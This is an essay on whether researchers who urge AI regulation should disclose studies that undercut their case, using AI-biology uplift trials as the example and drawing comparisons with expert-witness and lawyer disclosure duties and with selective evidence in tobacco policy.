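# Should safety advocates present evidence that undercuts their own policy recommendations?

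## The question and the people it applies to

People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often make their case in writing to a parliament, a regulator or a public inquiry. Some of them are researchers, who tend to know which findings in their field count against their recommendations. Should they include those findings?

Suppose a researcher is drafting a submission that urges legal limits on the most capable AI models. One of her reasons is that she thinks these models could help someone with no laboratory training make a dangerous virus. She can cite a good study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which compared novices who could use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with novices who had only the internet. On computer-based biology tasks, the group with AI was about four times as accurate, and access to AI raised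 novices' accuracy from roughly 5% to over 17%.

She also knows of a trial from the same month that points the other way. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory for eight weeks with either AI or the internet alone. The tasks modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) finished the core steps, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). It would be hard to dismiss this as a bad study, because the team registered its plan in advance and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

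The trial doesn't settle the matter. So few people in either group finished that it had, by the team's calculation, only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A pooled analysis the team added afterwards estimated the benefit of AI on a typical task at about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a handicap) to 2.62. Hong and colleagues also warn against reading their results as an estimate of worst-case risk. A fair-minded reader who learned of the trial would probably become somewhat less sure that AI lets novices make viruses, and so somewhat less sure of the case for limits.

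The trial is therefore undercutting evidence, meaning evidence that would lower a reasonable reader's confidence in the author's recommendation, even if it refutes nothing. Whether a study undercuts a recommendation depends on what the author is asking for. The same trial is no argument against a law that requires companies to test models in real laboratories, and Hong and colleagues call for more such testing.

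### What a policy submission is, and who reads it

A policy submission is a document sent to a legislature, regulator or government inquiry to influence a decision, such as written testimony to a congressional committee or a response to a ministry's public consultation. In Britain, a select committee, a cross-party group of members of Parliament (MPs) that scrutinises the government, opens an inquiry and invites written evidence from anyone. The House of Commons asks writers, in its *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022), to be brief, include factual information, and set out the actions they would like the government to take. The committee uses the submissions to question witnesses and write a report, and the government must formally respond to that report.

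MPs may never open the document. Humma and Copeland, in *Working with Select Committees*, a guide for academics from the University of Sussex, explain that one member of the committee's staff, who may be a specialist, a clerk or a PhD student, reads each submission. Staff then condense the submissions into briefing notes, which are probably all that most MPs see. The guide recommends writing for an intelligent MP who has ten minutes and knows only what has been in the news. Washington works in a similar way. In *“R&D” Means Something Different on Capitol Hill*, an essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, a scientist who went to work in the Senate argues that academics who try to influence policy keep overlooking the staffers.

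These staffers are short of time. In a Congressional Management Foundation survey of senior congressional staff (Goldschmidt 2024, *State of the Congress 2024*), 81% of those who gave an opinion said they felt overwhelmed by the demands of the job. Only 138 of some 2,700 people replied, so the figure is rough. Better evidence on how staff handle science comes from *Science communication in Congress* (Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues 2023), which is based on interviews with staffers working on energy, natural resources and science. In those interviews, 94% of staff named lack of time as an obstacle to using science when their office was still working out its position, and 67% did when it already had a position to defend.

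Akerlof and colleagues found that staff used science to support an established position 73% of the time and to form a new one 19% of the time. Energy and environment are among the most polarised subjects in Congress, so the split may be less lopsided elsewhere. Whichever way they used the science, more than two thirds of staff also named bias in their sources as an obstacle, so many already suspect that the people who write to them leave things out.

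A staffer who suspects that a study has been left out can sometimes find it. But *How researchers in UK Parliament engage with academic research* describes how even Parliament's own research staff, whose job is to give MPs impartial information, often cannot get past journal paywalls and feel they have no time to order single articles. In the US, the Akerlof team's 2024 post on the Evidence & Policy blog, *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence based policymaking*, says the team expects staff to do more of the work of finding science on less polarised issues, where advocacy groups are less likely to bring it to them. The laboratory trial is free to read, but a staffer would still have to know that it exists.

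The researcher is also competing for attention. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the US watchdog group POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any Big Tech firm, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 bills on AI by then, and calls for new rules had grown louder after two Anthropic researchers warned of human extinction, as Geo News reported in September. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that all of the money was on the side of no regulation, but POGO's reporter noted that some of the companies favour more oversight.

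Some readers will expect strong evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a loose and varied camp of policymakers and researchers who generally want compelling evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. A staffer from that camp would want to see the laboratory trial more than almost anything else in the researcher's files. The researcher is tempted to leave it out because she knows this.

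### Lying, misleading, omitting and selecting

People argue about whether it is "dishonest" to leave out a study, and the word covers several different acts.

Lying means saying something you believe is false so that the reader will believe it. The researcher would be lying if she had read the laboratory trial and wrote that nobody has tested whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory.

She could also mislead without writing a false sentence. Hong and colleagues report that the group with AI had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. If she quoted only that, readers would conclude that the trial showed a benefit. But none of those differences was statistically significant among all the participants, and the group with AI did no better on the main outcome, which the team had chosen in advance. She would mislead in the same way if she put the "four times as accurate" figure next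 to a sentence about home-made viruses without mentioning that those novices did no lab work.

Strategic omission means leaving out evidence one knows of because it would weaken one's case. Here the researcher cites the computer study accurately, says plainly that it was a computer study, and never mentions the trial. Whether this misleads a staffer depends on what he thinks he is reading. If he thinks it is a survey of the science, he will assume from her silence that no contrary study exists, but he may not if he thinks it is one side's case.

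Every writer also has to leave out some evidence for length. Northern Bridge's *Select Committees*, a web page for doctoral researchers, repeats the House of Commons' recommendation of no more than 3,000 words, and the *Guide to written evidence* from the Senedd (the Welsh Parliament) suggests a similar limit. Humma and Copeland tell academics to leave out their methods and give only findings and recommendations. The literature on AI and biology won't fit in that space. A writer who drops twenty minor papers, some helpful to her case and some not, has done nothing wrong.

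Omission and selection can produce the same text; they differ in the reason for leaving something out. There are respectable reasons to drop this trial. Few people finished, the models date from mid-2025, and part of the money came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up (Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design). The researcher can check her reason by imagining a trial with the same faults in which the people with AI finished far more often. If she would have put that trial in her opening paragraph, she did not leave this one out because of length.

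Parliamentary rules cover only part of this question. The House of Commons tells people to be honest in their evidence and warns that deliberately misleading a committee can amount to contempt of the House. Its tips for written submissions don't cover reporting findings that count against one's own recommendation. The Senedd advises people to provide evidence to support their views and not to be dishonest, and a writer could follow that advice exactly while omitting the trial. Courts ask more of expert witnesses and, on some points, of lawyers.

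### The roles a researcher can take

If the effect of leaving out evidence depends on what readers think the document is, it matters what kind of author the researcher appears to be. Roger Pielke Jr., a scholar of science policy, introduced the standard terms for these kinds of author in his book *The Honest Broker*. Its last chapter, *Making sense of science in policy and politics* (Pielke, 2007), argues that scientists can choose whether and how to engage with politics, and the book describes four roles they can choose from.

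The pure scientist does research and stays out of policy altogether, though Pielke, in a later online account of the scheme, doubts that many such people exist. The science arbiter answers decision-makers' factual questions, as an expert advisory committee does. The issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single outcome. The honest broker of policy alternatives lays out or even widens the range of options so that someone else can choose. Pielke compares this role to a travel website that shows all the flights. The four roles are ideal types, and he derives them from two disagreements, one about what science is for and one about how democracy works. A review of the book in American Scientist describes the two views of democracy. In the view Pielke names after James Madison, democracy is a contest of interest groups, and scientists join in like anyone else. In the view he names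 after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, experts use what they know to make the options clear to those who decide.

The same researcher would write quite different documents in each role. As an arbiter, she would answer the question "do current models help novices in the laboratory?" and would have to report both studies. As a broker, she might compare limits on models with mandatory laboratory testing, tighter checks on firms that sell synthetic DNA, and waiting for more trials, giving the evidence for and against each. As an advocate, she would argue for limits on models.

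Pielke calls advocacy a noble role in any democracy, and the one most people fall into by default when they bring their expertise to a decision. He thinks a single person can rarely be an arbiter or a broker on a heated subject, because nobody knows everything relevant and everyone has biases, so he would leave those jobs to committees. He objects to what he calls stealth issue advocacy, which is arguing for an outcome while posing as a pure scientist or an arbiter. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review of his book, his most prominent target is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, which he accuses of slipping this kind of advocacy into its analysis through its assumptions.

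It is hard to say which role the researcher is in when she writes to a select committee, partly because of the procedure itself. The House of Commons asks her for facts, which is an arbiter's work, and in the same list of tips asks what she wants the government to do, which is an advocate's. It calls her submission "evidence", as it would one from a trade association. Humma and Copeland urge academics to make specific recommendations in writing but, if the committee invites them to speak, to avoid being labelled for or against anything and to "remain independent and neutral". The Senedd asks people to say whether they are writing as a professional or in a personal capacity, but this is of limited help because a professional can be an arbiter or an advocate.

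A researcher can look like a stealth advocate without planning to. She puts her university address at the top of the page, cites a controlled study in the middle, and recommends one course of action at the end. Pielke's definition involves an intention to hide, which she may not have, but the staffer sees the same page either way. Pielke also warns that experts who call themselves mere "science communicators" and give their role no further thought are well on the way to stealth advocacy.

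### Three answers

One answer to the researcher's question is that anyone who recommends a policy to a government should always disclose the evidence they know of that undercuts it, if that evidence is sound and would matter to a reasonable reader. The rule would apply to a campaign group or a company's lobbyist as much as to a professor. It would not require an exhaustive search or equal space for both sides. In the researcher's case, a short paragraph on the laboratory trial and its limits would be enough.

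Another answer is to disclose according to role. An author who presents herself as a scientist reporting on the state of knowledge must include the trial, while one who writes openly as a campaigner may make the best honest case for her side and leave the other side to make its own. This answer draws partly on Pielke. The Breakthrough Institute's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?* notes that he accepts all four roles so long as scientists are open about which one they occupy. But that condition concerns how authors present themselves, and it does not by itself show that an open advocate may leave out a study she knows to be sound.

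The last view is that she may omit the trial when the stakes are high enough. If she believes that weak rules could lead to an irreversible catastrophe, and that mentioning the trial would make strong rules less likely, then on this view avoiding the catastrophe matters more than giving the committee a complete picture. Someone can hold this view and still refuse to lie or to mislead with true statements. But they have to say how high the stakes must be, how sure of the danger an author must be, and who gets to judge.

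## Expert witnesses and lawyers: when the law requires adverse facts

Courts have long faced the researcher's problem, and they settle it by role. A lawyer may argue for one side, but an expert witness, a specialist who gives the court an opinion on a technical matter, may not, even though one side usually chooses and pays the expert. Anyone who thinks a campaigner may leave out what a scientist has to include is proposing a similar division for policy, so where the courts draw the line and how well it holds are relevant to that proposal.

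### What an expert owes the court

The standard English list of an expert's duties comes from a 1993 shipping case, National Justice Compania Naviera v Prudential Assurance, which lawyers call *The Ikarian Reefer*. The judge, Peter Cresswell, criticised the experts and set out seven duties, which appear in full on the Expert Witness Institute's *Ikarian Reefer* page. An expert's evidence should be independent and not shaped by the pressures of litigation, and the expert should never act as an advocate. Experts who have too little data should say their opinions are provisional, and those who change their minds after the two sides have exchanged reports should tell the other side.

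The third duty bears most on the researcher. An expert should not "omit to consider material facts which could detract from his concluded opinion". Cresswell's wording requires the expert to consider adverse facts, which is weaker than requiring him to disclose them. An expert who read a contrary study, decided it was poor and never mentioned it would still have considered it. Another of the seven duties covers part of this gap. If an expert could not call the report the whole truth without some qualification, he has to state that qualification in the report.

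The current rules for civil cases in England and Wales go further. Practice Direction 35, published by the Ministry of Justice, keeps Cresswell's point that experts should consider facts that detract from their opinions, and adds requirements for the written report. Where specialists disagree, the report must summarise the range of opinion and give reasons for the expert's own view. The expert also signs a statement that the opinions in the report are "true and complete", and someone who signs without honestly believing it risks proceedings for contempt of court. Only the requirement to list sources leaves much room for omission, because it covers the literature the expert relied on and not the studies they rejected.

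If the researcher were an expert witness in a lawsuit about whether AI models help novices make viruses, she would have to consider the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. She would also have to report that some specialists find the trial reassuring while others think it too small to settle much, and explain why she takes her side. She could still conclude that the danger is real.

Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014), a test of independence is whether the expert would express the same opinion if the other party had given the same instructions. A researcher can similarly ask herself whether she would have included the trial if an AI company had commissioned her to review the evidence on novices and viruses.

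Some lawyers set a firm limit on the duty to disclose adverse facts. Speaight (2000), a barrister, accepts the duty in *The 'Cresswell' Principles of Expert Evidence* only for the questions that the lawyers have put to the expert. He quotes a judge, John Newey, who held that an expert need not speak out about matters nobody has asked about. Speaight imagines an obstetrician whom a patient accuses of pulling too hard on the forceps. The defence's own expert writes that the doctor did not pull too hard but pulled for too long, which did the same damage. The expert also writes that the doctor's stitching after the later Caesarean was careless.

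Speaight thinks it would be wrong for the defence lawyer to cut the sentence after "he did not pull too hard", because that would distort the expert's opinion on the question in dispute. But if the patient has not complained about the stitching, the lawyer may ask the expert to remove that passage, because a party has no obligation to tell its opponent how to improve their case.

This distinction makes sense in a lawsuit, where the patient's lawyers decide what to complain about and can ask to add the stitching if they learn about it. It suits the researcher less well because she would be choosing the question herself. She could say that her submission is about how much AI improves novices' answers on computer-based tasks, and that a trial in a real laboratory is outside the question. A committee's terms of reference are usually so broad that a writer could exclude almost any inconvenient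 study this way.

### Experts who held something back

English judges criticised several experts on these grounds in 2026. Bagot (2026) heard an orthodontist's appeal against his removal from the dental register in *Dr Michael Mew v The General Dental Council*. One expert had deliberately left the limitations of the data out of his report because he thought he could explain them when he gave evidence in person. The judge called this a "fundamental misunderstanding" of an expert's obligations, according to The Academy of Experts' *Not later. In the report*.

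The expert in Mew planned to disclose the limitations when asked, and he had good reason to expect the question because lawyers would be examining him. The judge still objected, because people need a report's caveats while they are reading it. A researcher who leaves the trial out of her submission and plans to mention it if an MP asks is doing the same thing, but she is much less likely to be asked, because most people who submit written evidence are never questioned.

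Bond Solon's *Experts left exposed in three recent High Court cases* describes Greening-Steer v Ainge, in which the claimant's expert accepted the claimant's account of his injuries and advised that he could not work. The expert later saw videos in which the claimant moved better than expected, but he changed his written opinion only slightly. Under cross-examination, he conceded that the only explanation was that the claimant had consciously exaggerated. Mr Justice Ritchie thought the expert should have put his true opinion in his last report.

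In Alexander v HCA International, also from 2026, one of the defendant's experts argued that the court should not discuss the evidence on a particular drug. The judge called that position untenable and gave the expert's evidence less weight. He also faulted the defence experts for requiring the 95% confidence a medical journal would want, when the court only needed to know whether the claimant would more likely than not have avoided pancreatitis. The difference between those standards also affects how the researcher should describe the laboratory trial. "No significant effect" is accurate for the main outcome, but the team's pooled estimate leaned towards a modest benefit from AI, and a reader deciding under uncertainty would want to know both.

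The duty to report the range of opinion came up in September in *JBX v Frimley Health NHS Foundation Trust* (Kinnier, 2026), a case about damages for a boy who suffered a severe brain injury after a hospital discharged him too early. His lawyers put the cost of caring for him in a home of his own at about £9.6 million, while the hospital trust argued for residential care at about £4.8 million. According to the Expert Witness Institute's summary of the judgment, the judge criticised some of the experts, particularly for failing to consider the range of opinion.

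The law firm Burges Salmon has warned clients that a one-sided expert report may look robust to them but fail to persuade a judge. In its example, a defence expert in a £2 million property claim says only that he could do the repairs for £1 million. The judge may give this view little weight because the expert hasn't considered whether £2 million is also within the reasonable range. The Academy of Experts similarly believes that a careful qualification often makes an opinion more credible. Both are advising people who work in front of judges, though, and judges have opposing counsel to point out omissions that a busy committee staffer may never notice.

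### Honest experts lean too

The experts in these cases may have known what they were doing, but an expert can also slant a report without meaning to. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues showed this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the risk posed by sex offenders. The experts first took a two-day workshop on the scoring tools. Some weeks later they came back for what they believed was a real consulting job and met a real lawyer, who told some of them that he worked for the prosecution and the others that he worked for the defence. His pep talk lasted 15 minutes, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. Everyone then scored the same files.

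Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest effect size (d) was 0.85, meaning the two groups' averages were 0.85 standard deviations apart. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution expert in that comparison scored the offender higher than about 80% of the defence experts did. The Psychopathy Checklist has a maximum of 40 points and requires judgments such as whether someone is "superficially charming". On that test, the gap was about three points in each of the three main cases.

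The gap was smaller on the Static-99R, a more mechanical tool. A forensic psychologist's account, republished as RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013), reports a significant difference on that tool in only one case of four. It also describes a lot of overlap between the two sides' scores. In one case, the prosecution's experts gave checklist scores from about 12 to 35, and the defence's from about 17 to 34. Many experts therefore showed no visible bias, and Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that most people in the field try to be objective. Still, the manipulation was weak compared with the weeks or months that a real expert may spend with a legal team, and the researchers could not tell from follow-up analyses which experts were susceptible.

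A policy researcher has probably chosen her side even if nobody hired her to reach a conclusion, and this can happen with expert witnesses too. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Most would accept work in capital cases from any party, but 18 would work for the defence and not the prosecution, and those 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly than the psychologists who would work for any party. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. People who work on AI safety have mostly chosen to because AI worries them, which is a good reason but means the field draws disproportionately on people who were already worried.

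Much of the slant in expert testimony comes from which true figures the expert chooses to report. For *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*, Chevalier and colleagues surveyed 109 experts about how they report an offender's risk. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour five-year reoffending rates and to include the margins of error. Those who usually worked for the prosecution preferred ten-year rates and comparison groups that made the risk look higher. The AI researcher has the same kind of choice when she reports the study of novices and computer-based biology tasks. She can write that AI made novices four times as accurate, or that novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong.

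Later experiments have not consistently reproduced the effect. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and students to judge an ambiguous allegation of child abuse for the defence, the victim's side or the court. The three groups' overall credibility ratings did not differ significantly. The defence's and the victim's experts did differ in which evidence they called most important, but the difference was barely significant (p = .047) and the sample was smaller than planned. The paper also reports that two earlier teams used the same materials and only one of them found the bias.

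Attempts to correct the bias have also been discouraging. Otzipka and Volbert had half of their participants lay out the evidence in a grid and score each item against three competing explanations, but this made no significant difference. One of the earlier teams told participants to consider the evidence on both sides, which did not help either. These results cast doubt on the researcher's private check of imagining the same trial with the opposite result. The check takes only a minute and is still worth doing, but passing it doesn't prove that she is being fair.

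### Lawyers, and the opponent who isn't there

English courts have ways to test expert evidence rather than relying on experts to correct themselves. Each side can send written questions to the other side's expert. If the experts meet, they must sign a joint statement of where they agree and disagree, with short reasons. A judge can have them give evidence together and question each other. Opposing lawyers may also find gaps in the evidence. In the JBX case, the boy's solicitors had produced some 40,000 pages of records but missed a set of case managers' notes and WhatsApp messages. The missing notes came out during the trial, after the hospital's barrister raised problems with disclosure and the judge demanded an explanation.

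Under these conditions, the law can let lawyers be partisan. US states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 3.3 covers candour towards a court, and the official comment on the version North Dakota Courts publish describes the advocate's task as presenting the client's case "with persuasive force". A lawyer may not offer evidence she knows to be false. She must also disclose any legal authority she knows binds the court and goes directly against her client, if the other side hasn't. But she has no general duty to volunteer damaging facts. One plausible reason for the difference is that the opponent can investigate the facts, while a court that misreads the law may go on to misapply it to people outside the case.

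Lawyers must disclose more in ex parte proceedings, where a judge hears only one side, as can happen with an emergency order. Under Rule 3.3(d), a lawyer must then tell the judge all the material facts she knows that the judge needs for an informed decision, "whether or not the facts are adverse", in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's wording. *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings*, a chapter in an American Bar Association book, explains that the judge depends wholly on the lawyer who shows up. The lawyer is still trying to win for her client, but she owes the judge more candour because nobody else is there to correct her.

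This may be the most useful idea the law offers for policy submissions, because it depends on whether anyone else can supply what the author leaves out, not on whether the author is a scientist or a campaigner. A researcher who briefs a staffer in private is in nearly the same position as a lawyer at an ex parte hearing. If she knows about the laboratory trial and the staffer does not, the staffer can learn of it in that conversation only from her.

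It is harder to say whether a public consultation is ex parte. *When Is Disclosure of 'Bad Facts' Required?*, an article on an opinion by the New York State Bar's ethics committee, explains that a hearing does not become ex parte just because an opponent who had notice stayed away. On that reading, the AI companies count as present even if they write nothing, because they know about the consultation, and an advocate could fairly argue that she has no duty to help them.

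But the duty exists for the judge's benefit, so whether the companies had a chance to raise the trial matters less to the staffer than whether it ended up in the file. Some of the companies also favour more regulation and have no more reason than she does to bring it up. Even if one of them does cite the trial, no one in an open consultation will cross-examine her on it or make her sign a joint statement with the company's scientist, as a court might.

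### What applies in front of a legislature

Rule 3.9 governs lawyers who speak for clients before legislatures and agencies. The Massachusetts version, the Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 3.9* (2015), requires them to disclose that they are representing someone and to follow Rule 3.3(a) to (c). They may not lie to the legislature, and they must disclose binding law that goes directly against them. But Rule 3.9 does not include 3.3(d), the duty to disclose adverse facts when no opponent is present. A company's lawyer could therefore testify in Boston against a bill on AI without mentioning a study they know supports it.

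The D.C. Bar's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 3.9* refers to Rule 3.3 as a whole. That probably changes little, because a hearing where several sides testify would hardly count as ex parte. According to the Nebraska Judicial Branch's comments, Rule 3.9 covers only official hearings and meetings at which the lawyer or client presents evidence or argument, and it may put lawyers under rules that don't apply to other advocates. The rule doesn't apply to a researcher who has no client or law licence.

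She does have to obey the general law on false statements. In the United States it is a crime to lie to a congressional committee about something material to its investigation, or to conceal a material fact by a trick or scheme. But courts have generally looked for a separate legal duty to disclose before treating silence as concealment, and a witness has no such duty to list the studies that contradict her, so leaving out the trial would not normally be a crime. The House of Commons' rule against misleading a committee would not normally cover the omission either.

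The House of Representatives also has a "Truth in Testimony" rule, but it is mostly about money. Witnesses from outside government must disclose federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, that relate to the subject of the hearing. Members can then see who might have influenced a witness, but a witness can fill in the form truthfully and still leave out evidence against their own position.

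The European Union comes closest to requiring lobbyists to be complete. Organisations that join its Transparency Register, a public list of lobbyists, accept a code of conduct under which the information they provide must be complete and not misleading. Read strictly, this could forbid lobbyists from leaving out a sound study they know of. But it could also mean only that organisations must give full details about themselves and not falsify what they hand over, and the code was not written with literature reviews in mind.

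## Tobacco: selective evidence from the industry and from health campaigners

Both sides of the fight over smoking gave the public and governments one-sided evidence. Cigarette companies did so to hide a danger they privately understood. Some health campaigners later did so to support a correct conclusion, so their case is closer to that of an AI researcher who believes the risks she describes are real.

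### How the cigarette companies used real studies

In December 1953 the heads of the main American cigarette companies met in New York to discuss new evidence linking smoking to cancer. Studies of patients had found that people with lung cancer were far more likely to be smokers than other people were, and scientists had just produced tumours in mice by painting cigarette tar on their skin. The companies hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, and on 4 January 1954 they published an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers.

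The statement said that the mouse experiments were not conclusive, that research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, and that the authorities did not agree on the cause. The companies also promised to fund research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", and they founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research, to do so. Some of this was accurate. Experts still disagreed in 1954, and the statistician Ronald Fisher went on disputing the link between smoking and lung cancer for several years.

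Much of the research was also genuine. The council gave grants to university scientists, who often did respectable work on the basic biology of cancer and heart disease that had little bearing on whether cigarettes caused either. The industry's lawyers chose other studies, called "special projects", that they hoped would help in court or before legislatures. The industry also collected findings by independent scientists that pointed to other causes, such as air pollution or heredity, and sent them to doctors and journalists. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". A doctor could have checked each finding the industry sent, found it accurate, and still come away with a false picture of the evidence. Philosophers of science have since built network models in which a propagandist misleads policymakers by sharing only genuine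 results.

The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a law against racketeering. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that they had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public about the harms of smoking and second-hand smoke, about nicotine addiction and about "light" cigarettes. She relied heavily on the companies' own documents, which showed that they had internally accepted much of what they denied in public. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

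Kessler ruled against the companies because they made statements they knew to be false or misleading and suppressed what their own research showed. She didn't hold that citing only favourable studies is fraud. But the selected studies made the companies' statements believable for decades, and a fact-checker who went through the studies one by one would not have caught the deception.

### The EPA's report on second-hand smoke

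By the 1980s the argument had spread to second-hand smoke. Non-smokers inhale much smaller doses than smokers do, so any effect on lung cancer is harder to detect. In December 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) completed a report that classed second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen and estimated that it caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers.

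The EPA pooled 11 American studies that compared non-smoking women whose husbands smoked with those whose husbands did not. It estimated that the women with smoking husbands were 19% more likely to get lung cancer, a relative risk of 1.19. The 90% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 1.04 to 1.35. This suggested a real increase, because the whole interval was above 1, the value that would mean no difference.

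Most medical researchers report a 95% interval, which is wider and so more likely to include 1. The EPA had used 95% in an earlier draft. It defended the change to 90% by arguing that smoking was already known to cause lung cancer, so nobody seriously expected second-hand smoke to prevent it, and the agency needed to test only for an increase in risk. Testing in one direction at the usual 5% level corresponds to a 90% interval.

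That is a respectable argument, but the EPA made it after changing its own practice, and the change favoured the conclusion it wanted. The change also seems to have gained the EPA little, since the published figures convert to a 95% interval of roughly 1.02 to 1.39, which still narrowly excludes 1. If the EPA had printed both intervals and explained its choice, it could have reached the same conclusion and given its opponents much less to criticise.

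Tobacco companies and growers sued the EPA over the report. In 1998 William Osteen, a federal judge in North Carolina, ruled that the agency had publicly committed itself to a conclusion before doing the research. He wrote that the record supported the accusation that it had "cherry picked" its data, and he struck down the chapters on lung cancer. In December 2002 an appeals court threw out his ruling for lack of jurisdiction, because the report didn't regulate anybody and so was not a final agency action that a court could review. The appeals court never decided whether Osteen was right about the statistics.

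Later reviews supported the EPA's conclusion. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, the World Health Organization's cancer body, classed second-hand smoke as carcinogenic in 2004. In 2006 the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, put the increase in lung cancer risk from living with a smoker at 20% to 30%, slightly above the EPA's figure. Fischer and Kraemer (2015), in *Meta-analysis of the association between second-hand smoke exposure and ischaemic heart diseases*, pooled 24 studies and found that second-hand smoke also had significant links with heart disease, stroke and chronic lung disease.

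### The Helena study

Campaigners made the more dramatic claim that banning smoking in public places sharply cuts heart attacks within months. The claim began in Helena, a small, isolated city in Montana that banned smoking in workplaces and public places in June 2002. Opponents got the ban suspended in court six months later, so researchers could compare the months with the ban against the same months in other years.

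Sargent, Shepard and Glantz (2004), in *Reduced incidence of admissions for myocardial infarction associated with public smoking ban*, counted heart-attack admissions at the only hospital in the area. The hospital admitted 24 people from Helena during the six months of the city's smoking ban, compared with an average of 40 in the same months of the years before and after. The famous 40% figure comes from this drop of 16 admissions. Admissions from the surrounding area, which the ban did not cover, rose slightly.

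The numbers were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop ran from 0.3 admissions to 31.7. Sargent and colleagues acknowledged that the city's size was a limitation, that some unobserved factor could explain the change, and that they had not measured how much smoke people were breathing. They concluded only that such laws "may be associated with an effect" on heart disease.

A short calculation suggests that 40% is too high. Regular exposure to second-hand smoke raises a non-smoker's risk of heart disease by about 30%. About 38% of Helena's heart-attack patients smoked, so about 25 of the usual 40 did not. If all 25 had regularly breathed smoke in public places, and the ban removed all of their extra risk at once, it would have prevented roughly seven or eight heart attacks, or about 19% of the total. According to the meta-analysis (a pooling of earlier studies) *The effects of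 smoke-free legislation on acute myocardial infarction*, the commentators Pechacek and Babb put the largest fall that could be expected at 18% to 19%. Sargent and colleagues suggested that the ban might also have led smokers to quit or cut down, but they had no data on this.

### Larger studies, smaller effects

Estimates of how much smoking bans reduce heart-attack admissions mostly shrank as researchers studied bigger populations. A study of Pueblo, Colorado, reported a fall of 27%, and one of New York State reported 8%. The nationwide Italian study *Effects of Italian Smoking Regulation on Rates of Hospital Admission* found a fall of 4% and cites a 2% fall in England. It attributes the larger figures elsewhere to most earlier studies not fully accounting for existing trends. Heart-attack admissions were already falling in many places, so a simple before-and-after comparison counts a decline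 that would have happened anyway as an effect of the ban.

Two American studies found no clear effect. Shetty, DeLeire and colleagues (2009), in *Changes in U.S. Hospitalization and Mortality Rates Following Smoking Bans*, used national hospital and death records to compare places that had restricted smoking with places that had not. After workplace bans, heart-attack admissions fell by 4.2% among working-age adults and rose by 2.0% among people aged 65 and over, but neither change was statistically significant.

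Shetty and colleagues then used the national data to imitate small studies like Helena's. They paired each hospital in an area with a ban with each hospital in an area without one, which gave 19,406 comparisons, and worked out what a researcher would have found in each. The average was close to zero. Falls of 10% or more were common, but so were rises of that size. They suggest that researchers who saw a rise may have thought it implausible and never submitted it to a journal. The published studies would then show only falls, even if every one of them was accurate.

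*A Nationwide Assessment of the Association of Smoking Bans and Cigarette Taxes* (Ho, Ross and colleagues, 2016) compared 390 counties that introduced comprehensive bans between 2001 and 2008 with 1,511 that introduced none. When the researchers allowed each county its own underlying trend in hospital admissions, the bans had no detectable effect on heart attacks. Without the county-level adjustments, the bans appeared to reduce heart attacks among people under 75, but also hip fractures. A smoking ban is unlikely to prevent broken hips within a few months, so the researchers concluded that the simpler method was picking up differences between the counties.

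### The campaigners' replies

Stanton Glantz, who did the statistics for the Helena study, responded to its critics and to the newer research in *Smokefree Laws Cut Heart Attacks (and other bad things)* (2017). He argues that people should look at all the evidence rather than a few disappointing studies. The Surgeon General's 2014 report had pooled 35 studies of comprehensive laws and found an average fall of 15%. Glantz says this is consistent with Helena's interval of about 1% to 79%, and that more data made the estimate more precise.

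He is right that the two results are compatible, but the confidence interval is so wide that almost any fall would have been. Its width is also a reason not to quote 40% to a legislature as the effect of a ban. The interval also doesn't allow for the chance that researchers studied Helena because its numbers looked striking. Michael Siegel, a public health researcher who supports smoking bans, thinks several of these cities were studied for that reason.

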